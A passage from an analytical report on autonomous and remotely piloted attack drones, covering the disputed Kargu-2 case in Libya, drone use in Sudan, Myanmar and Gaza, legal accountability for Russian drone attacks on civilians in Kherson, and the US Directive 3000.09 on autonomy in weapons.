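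Price affects what soldiers buy. Euromaidan Press found that when an attachment is expensive, pilots often prefer to spend the money on another drone. But neither army has yet turned away from cable because of higher fibre prices. Ukraine roughly tripled its deliveries in early 2026 while its defence ministry was complaining about fibre prices, and Russian use seems to have grown too. Crews evidently value a clear picture and a secure link enough to pay more for them, at least while governments pay much of the cost.

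Autonomy is only one way for front-line units to overcome jamming. Another is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable. A government that wanted pilots to stay in control could make the cable cheaper for its units, for example by subsidising fibre or buying it in bulk. If fibre stays expensive while guidance modules keep improving, more units will probably choose autonomous guidance, especially for short flights on which the pilot can keep a radio link until lock-on.

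## Small drones in Libya, Sudan, Myanmar and Gaza

Cheap attack drones have spread to many wars since 2020, and both armies and armed groups fly them. There is much less evidence that autonomy has spread with them. The best-known case, from Libya in 2020, depends on two sentences in a UN report. In Sudan, Myanmar and Gaza, people seem to have steered most of the small drones that witnesses and reporters have described.

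### Two sentences about the Kargu-2

By early 2020, Khalifa Haftar's forces had been attacking Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-backed government, for almost a year. Turkey supported the government with warships, air defences, military advisers and drones. The government announced an offensive on 27 March, and by early June Haftar's troops had retreated from the city.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the country's arms embargo, wrote that drones had "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a quadcopter that the Turkish state-owned company STM built to dive at its target and explode. The Panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

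Several publications concluded that a robot might have hunted people on its own for the first time. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots went further in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* and treated autonomous use as fact.

The Panel wrote only that larger remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons had attacked the convoys, and it didn't specify which weapon hit what. The passage gives no place, date or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. It describes how the weapons were programmed but doesn't show that any of them attacked without a link to an operator.

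James Vincent made this last point in a Verge article that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross's website. Vincent also wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the Panel's report those words describe losses of Pantsir air-defence systems. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer, told Vincent that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

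The Panel's description would also fit terminal guidance. With a TFL-1, for example, the pilot chooses the target and the drone needs no data link after lock-on. Only the word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 searched for targets itself. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that a Kargu-2 that only locked on to targets would resemble a heat-seeking missile.

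The Panel's list of embargo violations includes the Israeli Harpy, which can certainly pick its own targets. The Panel identified one in Libya on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before it identified the Kargu-2. Headlines focused on the Kargu-2, probably because it can attack people, while the Harpy attacks radars.

### STM's denial

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked autonomously. He told Nikkei Asia that an operator must press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, according to The EurAsian Times. He said the software only navigated and distinguished between people, animals and vehicles. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the Panel's account. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order.

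Demir's answer settles the matter only if Turkish soldiers flew the drones under that procedure. The Panel described an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers, and no public account identifies the drone crews.

Güleryüz's answer is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the Panel. An operator could have pressed a button to lock on to a truck, and the drone could then have finished the attack without a link. The operator could have cancelled the strike only while the link worked.

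STM's marketing makes the denial less convincing. The company had advertised software that could respond to moving targets, including people. In 2025, it called a new Kargu that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", and it says each drone in its swarm system can make its own decisions. But these are later products and advertising claims, so they are weak evidence of what a Libyan or Turkish crew did in 2020.

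Kargu-2 drones probably attacked Haftar's forces in Libya, and some may have finished their attacks without a link to an operator. There is no good public evidence that any of them chose its own target.

### What proof would require

The Russian drone's missing antenna and readable code gave investigators in Zaporizhzhia much better evidence. Similar wreckage from Libya might have been less conclusive, because the Kargu-2 has both manual and autonomous modes. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, told Vincent that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in either mode. UNIDIR adds that even taking a weapon apart doesn't always show what it can do.

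Proof would require evidence about the particular flight. The drone's records might show whether a person had marked the target, and the crew could testify. Recordings of radio traffic could show whether the drone was in contact with its operator, although a working link would not prove that the operator had chosen the target. No such evidence about Libya seems to be public, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still describes a dispute between STM and analysts who think the weapon was fully autonomous.

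The Panel held Turkey responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya in violation of the embargo, but the people who chose the weapon's settings and launched it remain unknown.

### Sudan: many drones, little sign of autonomy

Sudan's war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of Darfur's Janjaweed militias. *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026) reports that the RSF flew short-range drones in Khartoum in the first month. The army then began arming civilian drones with Ukraine's help. Some Ukrainian know-how therefore reached Sudan directly, but before guidance modules were common in Ukraine.

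A researcher at the British think tank RUSI said in a podcast, *How a Middle Eastern superpower is fuelling the Sudan war* (2025), that both sides in Sudan's war also improvised drones around Khartoum. Both sides have since acquired FPV drones. Former air force pilots told Sudan Tribune that crews use them against groups of soldiers, light armour and snipers (*Sudan drone warfare kills thousands as both sides secure advanced technology*, 2026).

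The newspaper also reports that the RSF drops 120-millimetre mortar shells from modified commercial drones. A shell of that size usually weighs 13 kilograms or more, so these drones must be much bigger than an infantry quadcopter.

Attacks on single snipers suggest that small units fly some of these drones. None of these accounts identifies who buys the drones or what rank of officer approves a strike. The larger drones, such as the army's Turkish Akıncı and the RSF's Chinese CH-95, need airfields and are almost certainly under higher command.

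Casualty figures usually combine the two. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites data from the research group ACLED showing that drone attacks in Sudan killed at least 2,670 people, including fighters, in 2025. Zaidan cites a UN official's figure of more than 1,100 civilian deaths from drones in the first half of 2026, about 80% of all recorded civilian deaths. These figures don't show how many people small units killed or whether any drone was autonomous.

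Foreign governments supply much of the equipment. ACLED (2024) says the Sudanese army's drone technology comes from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and the RSF's comes through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which had by then denied involvement. Al-Monitor's *RSF turns to drones, new fronts as Sudan battlefield pressure grows* (2026) interprets a wave of RSF drone attacks that August as a sign that its supply lines were limited.

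Small RSF units also carry jammers in backpacks, and vehicles carry more powerful ones, according to allAfrica's *When the Sky No Longer Belongs to the Army*. But none of the accounts cited here mentions guidance modules or fibre-optic cable in Sudan. The closest reference is a retired brigadier's complaint in Sudan Tribune that "poor programming" had contributed to civilian deaths, and he may have meant coordinates entered before launch.

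Autonomy could still have gone unnoticed, because investigators in Sudan often struggle to establish who flew a drone, and without knowing that they have little chance of finding out what its software did. New Lines' *Drones Are Reshaping Sudan’s Civil War* describes a strike in Kordofan on a vehicle carrying displaced people, which killed a 17-year-old called Ahmed and his uncle. The army and the RSF were both fighting in the area, so either could have been responsible.

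The pressure to adopt autonomy also differs between wars. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull compare Sudan with Mali and Chad, and describe access to drones and countermeasures as "dynamic and competitive" in Sudan but asymmetric in Chad. Crews whose opponents can't jam their drones have little reason to buy autonomous guidance, so it is more likely to appear in Sudan than in Chad.

### Myanmar's workshops and Gaza's infantry

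Myanmar's resistance groups had no air force when they took up arms after the military coup of February 2021. Some built drone units using commercial drones, imported parts and 3D printers. In October 2023, an alliance of three ethnic armies began an offensive in northern Shan State, and its drone crews dropped many small bombs on military outposts. The military later expanded its own use of drones and jammers.

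These groups acquired, altered and used drones with no defence ministry to approve what they did. Their best-known attacks are evidence that drones have spread, but not that autonomy has, because they were bombings of fixed positions. A pilot can hover a drone above an outpost and drop a bomb without terminal guidance, which would be more useful against moving vehicles or where the army jammed the final approach.

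In Gaza, both Hamas and the well-equipped Israeli army use small drones. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used quadcopters to drop explosives on cameras and remote-controlled machine guns along the Israeli border. Israeli infantry fly quadcopters to look inside buildings and tunnels before entering.

Palestinian witnesses and foreign doctors have also described quadcopters shooting at civilians. A witness can see that a drone fired, but usually can't tell whether a pilot or software aimed it, so these accounts may be evidence of unlawful attacks but don't show that the drones were autonomous. Much of the reporting about AI in Gaza concerns software that helped intelligence officers select targets for air strikes, not quadcopters.

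The SMASH rifle sight, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, gives Israeli soldiers a documented form of automatic tracking. A soldier marks a target through the sight and holds the trigger, and the software tracks the target and times the shot so that the bullet should hit. This resembles lock-on, since the soldier picks the target and the software helps with the rest. But the soldier can stop the shot by releasing the trigger before the rifle fires. A bullet also reaches a nearby target in under a second, which leaves much less time for a civilian to step into view than the last 500 metres of a drone's flight.

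### What an armed group would need

The table separates three developments that reports often treat as one.

| What might spread | What a group would need | Evidence from these wars |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | Commercial drones or parts, explosives and pilots | Strong in Sudan, Myanmar and Gaza |
| Guidance that resists jamming | Ready-made modules or cable, and some training | Plausible in Libya; absent from the accounts of Sudan cited here |
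| Area search | Reliable recognition software and extensive testing | The UN Panel's account of Libya, which STM disputes |

Most armed groups could afford guidance modules and, if Horowitz is right about young organisations, could adopt them quickly. Supply would be a bigger problem because they may have to rely on smugglers or a foreign government, whereas Ukrainian brigades can order modules from companies that also train soldiers and fix faults.

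Skilled people are also scarce, although one capable hobbyist can build recognition software. Making that software work reliably on a weapon requires regular reports of what went wrong.

Ukraine's greatest advantage may be the amount of combat experience it can learn from. New Lines cites ACLED's count of 500 drone strikes in Sudan in 2025. Ukraine recorded about 2,200 drone hits a day that year, so it matched Sudan's annual total about every five and a half hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap because ACLED probably misses many small attacks at the front. But no armed group is likely to have as many verified strike videos, or as many manufacturers competing to use them.

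A group could avoid most of this work by getting a finished weapon from a foreign government, as Libya's government did with the Kargu-2. UNIDIR expected the earliest users of lethal autonomous weapons to be actors willing to accept unreliable technology, rather than the rich states leading its development. So far, the strongest evidence of their use concerns Russia, which has a large drone industry but has used them near civilians while they were unreliable. Armed groups may follow once the weapons are for sale, especially if they care little about hitting the wrong people.

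### Rules for groups that sign no treaties

Armed groups can't join the Geneva Conventions, but the law of war still binds them. Article 3, common to all four conventions, applies to every party in a civil war. It prohibits violence against people taking no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Customary law, which doesn't depend on signing a treaty, also requires armed groups to observe distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol II adds duties for organised groups that control territory, if their country has joined it, as Libya and Sudan have but Myanmar has not.

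These rules apply whether a pilot or software steers the drone. An RSF crew that sent an area-search drone to a road full of displaced families would break the rules if the drone couldn't distinguish those families from soldiers. But none of the rules mentions autonomy or requires a person to approve each target. Article 36 requires only states to review weapons, and the American directive binds only American forces.

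The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed more specific rules in a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces. It wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and to limit where and for how long others may operate. An armed group could adopt part of this without signing a treaty, for example by ordering its crews never to let a drone search for people. Dozens of groups have made similar pledges about landmines through Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation.

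Enforcement is harder. Members of armed groups can be prosecuted for war crimes, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has warned that drone strikes on civilian facilities in Sudan may be war crimes. But a prosecutor has to connect a strike to a person, and in Ahmed's case nobody has even established which side was responsible.

Political pressure may reach a group's leaders sooner. Residents of two towns in North Kordofan described a new RSF drone campaign in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sudan's RSF steps up deadly drone attacks on frontline cities* (2026). The group had apparently reduced such attacks for several weeks before that under international pressure. If the pressure was the reason, its leaders could restrain their drone crews when they wanted to.

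Foreign suppliers are easier to identify than crews, but they also ignore rules. Turkey sent the Kargu-2 to Libya despite the embargo, and an Amnesty International researcher told New Lines that various actors frequently violate the embargo on Darfur. But suppliers decide what software their weapons carry. A government that gave an armed group drones with lock-on but no search mode would limit what its crews could do, at least until someone replaced the software.

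## Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson: who answers for a strike

Nobody has established which side flew the drone that killed Ahmed in Sudan, but in Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, investigators have traced attacks on civilians to particular Russian units and, in a few cases, to individual pilots. Much of their evidence is video from the drones' cameras. The pilots flew by hand and could see the people they attacked, so human control did not protect those people, though it did leave evidence of what the pilots intended. Much of that evidence would be missing if software had chosen the targets.

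### Attacks along the Dnipro

Russian troops withdrew from Kherson across the Dnipro River in November 2022. From July 2024, drone crews on the far bank systematically attacked civilians in the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the river, according to the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025). The UN Human Rights Council set up the Commission in March 2022.

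Most of the drones were commercial quadcopters that soldiers had adapted to drop explosives. Crews followed people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus. A 33-year-old man told the Commission that in January 2025 he hid under a tree and a drone stopped above him. He jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive, which wounded his leg in five places. Some pilots attacked ambulances. Others waited to attack a car until it had stopped and its passengers had opened the doors, which probably made the blast deadlier.

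The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (October 2025) extended the findings to three regions and more than 300 kilometres of river. By then, drone crews were also burning houses. One drone would break a hole in the roof, a second would drop an explosive or a bottle of flammable liquid through it, and others would hover nearby to stop anyone putting out the fire.

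The Commission relied on Ukrainian officials for its casualty figures. *Ten Russians identified over drone "safari" attacks on civilians in Kherson Oblast* (Romanenko, 2026) reports later counts from Ukrainian prosecutors, and *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports later counts from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. The counts cover different areas and periods, so they don't form a trend.

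| Reported by | Area | Period | Killed by drones | Injured by drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, May 2025 | Two districts of Kherson region | June 2024 to March 2025 | 146 | 1,405 |
| UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, October 2025 | Three regions | From July 2024 | Over 200 | Over 2,000 |
| Romanenko, June 2026 | Kherson region | From February 2022 | Over 300 | Nearly 3,000 |
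| UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, November 2026 | All Ukraine, short-range drones only | October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

Attacks with all types of weapons killed six civilians and injured 105 in Kherson region in October 2026, fewer than in previous months. The monitoring mission thinks a temporary ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from the city, may partly explain the drop. The mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region during the ceasefire, which suggests that Russian commanders could restrain their drone crews when they chose to.

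The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. It also found that they had committed murder as a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians under the policy of a state or organisation. It inferred the policy from the use of the same methods over a wide area for many months, and from the lack of any known Russian effort to stop the attacks. In May 2025, it wrote that the attacks might also amount to forcible transfer, because they had driven thousands of people from their homes, and by October it had concluded that they did.

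The Commission's findings meet the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", as Euromaidan Press' *UN traces Kherson’s “human safari” up the chain of command* (2025) explains. A criminal court requires stronger proof. Russia did not answer 35 written requests from the Commission. It accuses Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas, but the Commission could not enter those areas to investigate and reached no conclusion.

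### From a video to a pilot

Russian Telegram channels posted hundreds of videos of the attacks. The Commission geolocated 124 of them for its first report and 247 for its second by matching the buildings and roads in each video to a real place. It then found some of the victims, interviewed both them and witnesses, and collected death certificates and medical reports.

The footage could only have come from the attacking drones, so the people who posted it probably belonged to the crews' units or were close to them. In their posts, they credited units of Russia's 18th Combined Arms Army and its Dnepr Group of Forces. The Commission confirmed that both were operating in the area and identified some of their commanders. By October, it had also identified individual drone operators but did not publish their names.

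The channels chose what to post, so the videos can't be used to estimate what share of all Russian drone strikes hit civilians, but they are much better evidence about the attacks they show. Most of those attacks took place in daylight, and the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment nearby, so an honest mistake seems unlikely. The captions make it even less likely, because one post marked about 45 square kilometres on a map as a "red zone" and others declared any transport in the zone a legitimate target.

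To convict someone, a prosecutor also has to prove who was flying the drone. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Ukraine* describes the first conviction of a drone operator in Kherson region. In May 2023, Corporal Stepan Suminin dropped a grenade on a man who had been hiding in roadside bushes with his wife. That day, Suminin sent his brother a photograph of the armed drone and described the attack. He wrote that "any male person is a target". In June 2025, a Ukrainian court sentenced him in his absence to 12 years in prison.

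Suminin's conviction was the only one of its kind in the region at the time, although police and prosecutors there had opened 3,339 cases over drone attacks. Few pilots leave a written confession, and the region's chief war crimes prosecutor said operators were extremely difficult to identify because they could be 5 to 15 kilometres from the place they hit.

In June 2026, prosecutors named ten more suspects, all from the 404th Motor Rifle Regiment, and have since sent the case to court. *Censor.NET* reports in *Investigation completed into 10 Russian military personnel involved in drone attacks* that one suspect twice attacked rescue workers responding to earlier shelling. Some of the drones in the case were controlled through fibre-optic cables.

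### What human control did and did not do

A person chose each of these targets, watched it on live video and could usually have called off the strike up to the last moment. A rule requiring that much human control would not have outlawed the attacks. They were already illegal under the ban on attacking civilians, which Russian commanders failed to enforce.

Supporters of a control rule can fairly answer that it is meant to work alongside the ban by ensuring that someone is in a position to obey it. Kherson adds another argument for such a rule. The pilots could see their victims and chose to attack them, so the video is evidence of intent. The Commission wrote that the live cameras left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators".

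Suppose instead that a Russian crew had launched a Molniya without an antenna and the drone's software had selected a bus as the target. The drone would have sent back no video, so nobody could have posted any. No pilot would have seen the passengers, and the crew might never have learned what the drone hit.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to an operator, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. This is one man's account, without published records, but it is the most specific public claim that Ukrainian drones have killed people while searching an area on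 their own. If a civilian had been there, the operators would have found out only after the attack.

Investigators would still have some evidence after such a strike. They could look for the launch order, the boundaries of the search area, the target type and the software version. These records might be as damning as a video. If a crew drew its search area around the "red zone" and told the software to attack any vehicle, those settings would show its intent.

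A crew that chose "military truck" as the target would be much harder to convict, because it could blame the software for hitting a bus. Repeated strikes of this kind would be stronger evidence than a single one, which would prove little. In the invented example of trucks on an ordinary road, 36% of the trucks the software marked as military were civilian. If a crew that knew this error rate sent ten drones, and each attacked one marked truck at random, the crew could hardly claim to be surprised by hitting a civilian truck, because the chance of hitting at least one would be about 99%.

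Courts might still disagree about whether that crew intended to attack civilians. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires that a person meant to cause a result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard, recklessness, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo.

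Courts already convict people over weapons that nobody watches all the way to the target. In August 2025, a Ukrainian court gave a Russian lieutenant colonel, Dmitry Zharkikh, a life sentence in his absence for commanding a 2022 artillery attack that killed 13 civilians in central Kherson, according to IWPR's *Life Sentence Issued in First Verdict Over Kherson Shelling* (2025). If a drone searched an area for targets on its own, prosecutors would likewise have to concentrate on whoever chose the place and time of the attack.

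### What each person must have known

The table gives the main rules in simplified form. Those for individuals follow the Rome Statute, and national courts may apply different ones.

| Who | Grounds for responsibility | Required knowledge or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Attacked civilians | Knew they were civilians and meant to attack them |
| Commander who gave the order | Ordered the crime | Meant it to happen, or knew it would |
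| Commander who failed to act | Did not prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | Knew of them, or should have known |
| Programmer or company manager | Helped someone commit the crime | Acted in order to help the crime happen |
| State | Its forces broke the law of war | No individual's guilt needed |

A Russian pilot might plead that he was forced to act. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2026) includes deserters' accounts of commanders beating or shooting soldiers who refused to join assaults. A real threat of death can be a defence, but an order alone does not excuse attacking people who are obviously civilians. The mocking captions on many videos also don't suggest reluctance.

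The case against commanders depends on what they knew. Suminin's commander received messages in which Suminin admitted the attack. Higher up, Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky, who commands the Dnepr Group, briefed Russia's defence minister in July 2025 on a system that tracks how the group uses its drones. A commander with such a system would find it hard to deny knowing about attacks that went on for a year, especially when videos of them were public. Euromaidan Press traces the chain of command up to President Vladimir Putin, but his position doesn't prove what he knew about these strikes.

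Investigators can also infer what a commander knew from the circumstances. The United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026) reports on the Commission's later inquiry into attacks on heating systems, which concluded that the commanders who ordered the attacks knew that people in large cities depended on heating in winter. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a commander who sent area-search drones over a busy town must have known they would encounter civilian cars.

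Suppliers are harder to hold responsible. Many of the Kherson drones came from the Chinese company DJI, which says it stopped doing business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and forbids its dealers to sell for combat use. The ICC can try people but not companies, and selling a camera drone to a stranger hardly shows an intent to help kill a pedestrian. A programmer who improved targeting software after seeing it used on civilians would have a weaker defence. Some other international courts have convicted people who knowingly helped a crime without wanting it to happen.

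Under Additional Protocol I, Russia is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if no one is convicted, and may have to pay compensation. In practice, it is very hard to force a state to pay.

### When a unit has altered the weapon

The Kherson crews fitted commercial quadcopters with release mechanisms. This made it harder to blame the manufacturer but left the pilot's responsibility unchanged, because the pilot still chose whom to attack. With altered targeting software, the software could make that choice instead.

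Suppose a brigade receives drones whose software recognises military trucks. A technician in the brigade's workshop installs a new version that recognises them from farther away but sometimes mistakes a bus for a truck. He tests it on a few videos and tells nobody about the change. A pilot sends one of the drones to search a road, and it destroys a bus.

The company can reply that its software was no longer on the drone. The technician was careless but did not want to kill civilians, and the pilot believed the drone would attack only trucks. The commander had approved the original version and did not know about the new one. Commanders can be responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about. But if neither the technician nor the pilot had the intent that a war crime requires, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

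The state would still be responsible, but a court might have nobody to convict. National military law can partly fill this gap by punishing carelessness. If installing unapproved targeting software were an offence, a prosecutor would only have to prove that the technician installed it. A commander who allowed it could be guilty of a separate offence. Both charges would depend on a record of what software was on the drone when it took off, which record-keeping duties like those in the US Senate's 2026 rules would help to provide.

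### Who checks software from a workshop

A weapons review is meant to catch such faults before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as is the case for blinding lasers. They also check whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.

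A weapons review considers a weapon's expected use, not every possible abuse. A quadcopter that drops a grenade exactly where its pilot wants would probably pass, so a review would not have prevented the attacks in Kherson. A review would be more useful for software that chooses targets, because a fault in the software can kill civilians even if the whole crew obeys the law.

Article 36 doesn't mention modifications, but a 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises states to review an existing weapon if a change alters its function, and to review later changes to a weapon that has already passed. A stronger battery would rarely warrant a new review, but adding area search plainly would, as would a new recognition model that changes which objects the drone attacks. Extending the lock-on distance, as Underdog's updates did, is less clear because the pilot still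 chooses the target, but a careful reviewer would probably review the drone again.

The duty to review the legality of new weapons falls on the state, even when a corporal in a brigade workshop writes the software. Ukraine and Russia have both joined Additional Protocol I, which sets out this duty. States don't have to publish their reviews, and many have no known procedure for doing them. There seems to be no public record of a legal review of software from a Ukrainian workshop, and public accounts of codification, the state's approval process, don't describe one. Some reviews may take place in secret, but the ministry can't review software it doesn't know about.

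A state could make the task manageable by approving some kinds of change in advance. A brigade might be allowed to retrain its tracking software if the new version passed a fixed test on recorded footage and the brigade reported the result. Any change that let the drone choose its own target would need the ministry's approval. The test would miss some faults, but it might have caught the confusion between buses and trucks.

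### Ukraine's policy and the argument from survival

UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ministry has rules for particular systems, perhaps drones that intercept other drones, but no general policy. Units could use the TFL-1 under jamming if the rules required a person to verify the target at lock-on, but not if they required it in the last seconds of every strike.

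Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under constant pressure to defer to the software. The pilots in Kherson were not deferring to software, but the danger is real when a pilot has seconds to approve a box that software has drawn around a blurred vehicle. Giving pilots better pictures and more time is a better response to that danger than removing them.

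Hoskins also said that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible" and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. This is plausible as a prediction. Some people go further and treat the debate as a luxury for countries at peace. Ukraine has too few soldiers, its enemy is testing the same technology, and delaying for months to carry out legal checks could lead to more deaths and lost territory.

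The law of war was written in the expectation that both sides would believe they were fighting for something vital. The preamble to Additional Protocol I says that the protocol's protections don't depend on the causes of the conflict or the cause either side claims to be fighting for. The rules also allow for the pressures of combat by requiring an attacker to take only feasible precautions, which means those that are practicable in the circumstances. A crew under fire therefore doesn't have to do everything that a headquarters could do in a week.

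The best legal support for the argument from survival is a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice. A divided court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. This is a weak basis for exempting attacks by cheap drones from the duty to distinguish a bus from a truck, because the opinion concerned nuclear weapons and the court said that even their use would have to comply with the law of war.

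No treaty specifically bans terminal guidance or area search, so Ukraine doesn't need an exemption to use terminal guidance, or even area search where its forces have good reason to believe there are no civilians. It does have to justify its choice of place, target and software. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media that there was "a need, clearly, for clarity". A short public policy would provide some. It could define verification, name the official who approves area search and require units to report changes to targeting software.

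Ukrainian courts would probably have to enforce such a policy. Ukraine joined the ICC in January 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. Lawyers disagree about whether the declaration fully achieves this. If a Ukrainian drone searching an area for targets hit a bus in occupied territory, Russia would call it murder. Ukraine could use good records to show where the crew had told the drone to search and what it was meant to attack. Without such records, even an honest Ukrainian prosecutor might be unable to tell an accident from a crime.

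## The US directive on autonomous weapons and drones for every squad

Ukraine has no general public policy on autonomous weapons, but the United States has had one since November 2012. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires two senior reviews for most autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rewrote the directive in January 2023 but kept most of its substance, as Lawfare noted at the time.

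This procedure suits a missile that takes years to develop. But since July 2025, the Pentagon has been trying to give every squad cheap attack drones and to let units buy and modify them. A software update can turn some drones of this kind into autonomous weapons.

### What the directive covers

The directive binds the whole department and covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons. It excludes mines, unarmed drones, cyber tools and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. An FPV drone that a pilot flies into a truck by radio or fibre-optic cable is therefore probably excluded too, but it comes under the directive once software takes over the steering.

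Weapons under the directive must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the text doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which the military uses the weapon.

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each strike, although many people assume it does. Horowitz (2025) points this out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* and adds that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the adoption-capacity theory, worked in the Pentagon office that wrote the 2023 version.

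Even Pentagon officials have wrongly said that the policy requires a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who worked on defences against small drones saying this in 2021. A department official made much the same claim in June 2026 in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The mistake can discourage developers from proposing weapons that the policy allows and reassure the public about a safeguard that doesn't exist.

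Some of the directive's other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or prompt the operator for instructions. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the software performs. The military must also test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it.

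### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

The first senior review comes before formal development, once engineers have a preliminary design. The reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

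The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. By then the military must have demonstrated what it planned, with test results, operator training and a completed legal review. It must also have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in an unintended way.

Four groups of weapons can skip both reviews:

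- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them from sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects and an operator can intervene.
- Weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, on the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does.

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, belongs to the second group. Its operator can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles are coming in for a person to track. A turret like Sky Sentinel would probably be exempt too if it guarded an American base and a soldier could stop it firing. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review, and officials are supposed to record why the exemption applies under the department's purchasing rules.

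In cases of urgent military need, any reviewing official can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver covers only the senior review, so the duties to test the weapon and check its legality remain.

### One drone in two categories

Suppose an American brigade buys FPV drones with a guidance module like the TFL-1. The directive applies because the software steers the last part of the flight. The pilot still picks the target, and the directive expressly includes terminal guidance towards an operator-selected target in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the drone has no other mode that the military intends to use autonomously, it is exempt from senior review.

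This result doesn't change if jamming prevents the pilot from calling off the strike, because the category depends on who selected the target.

If the same drone carries software that searches a square on the map for trucks, nobody picks the particular truck. Under the directive, an operator cannot select a general class of target such as "any truck" as a group, so the drone counts as autonomous. No other exemption applies, because the drone attacks instead of defending and uses lethal force. It needs senior approval even if crews use the search mode on one flight in a hundred, because the rule covers weapons that have both modes.

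| Use of the drone | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers it to impact | Probably outside the directive | No |
| Pilot locks on and software steers | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Crew sends it to find a particular convoy | Semi-autonomous if other vehicles are unlikely to be in view | No |
| It searches an area for any truck | Autonomous | Yes |
| It defends a base against drones, with an operator supervising | Autonomous | No |

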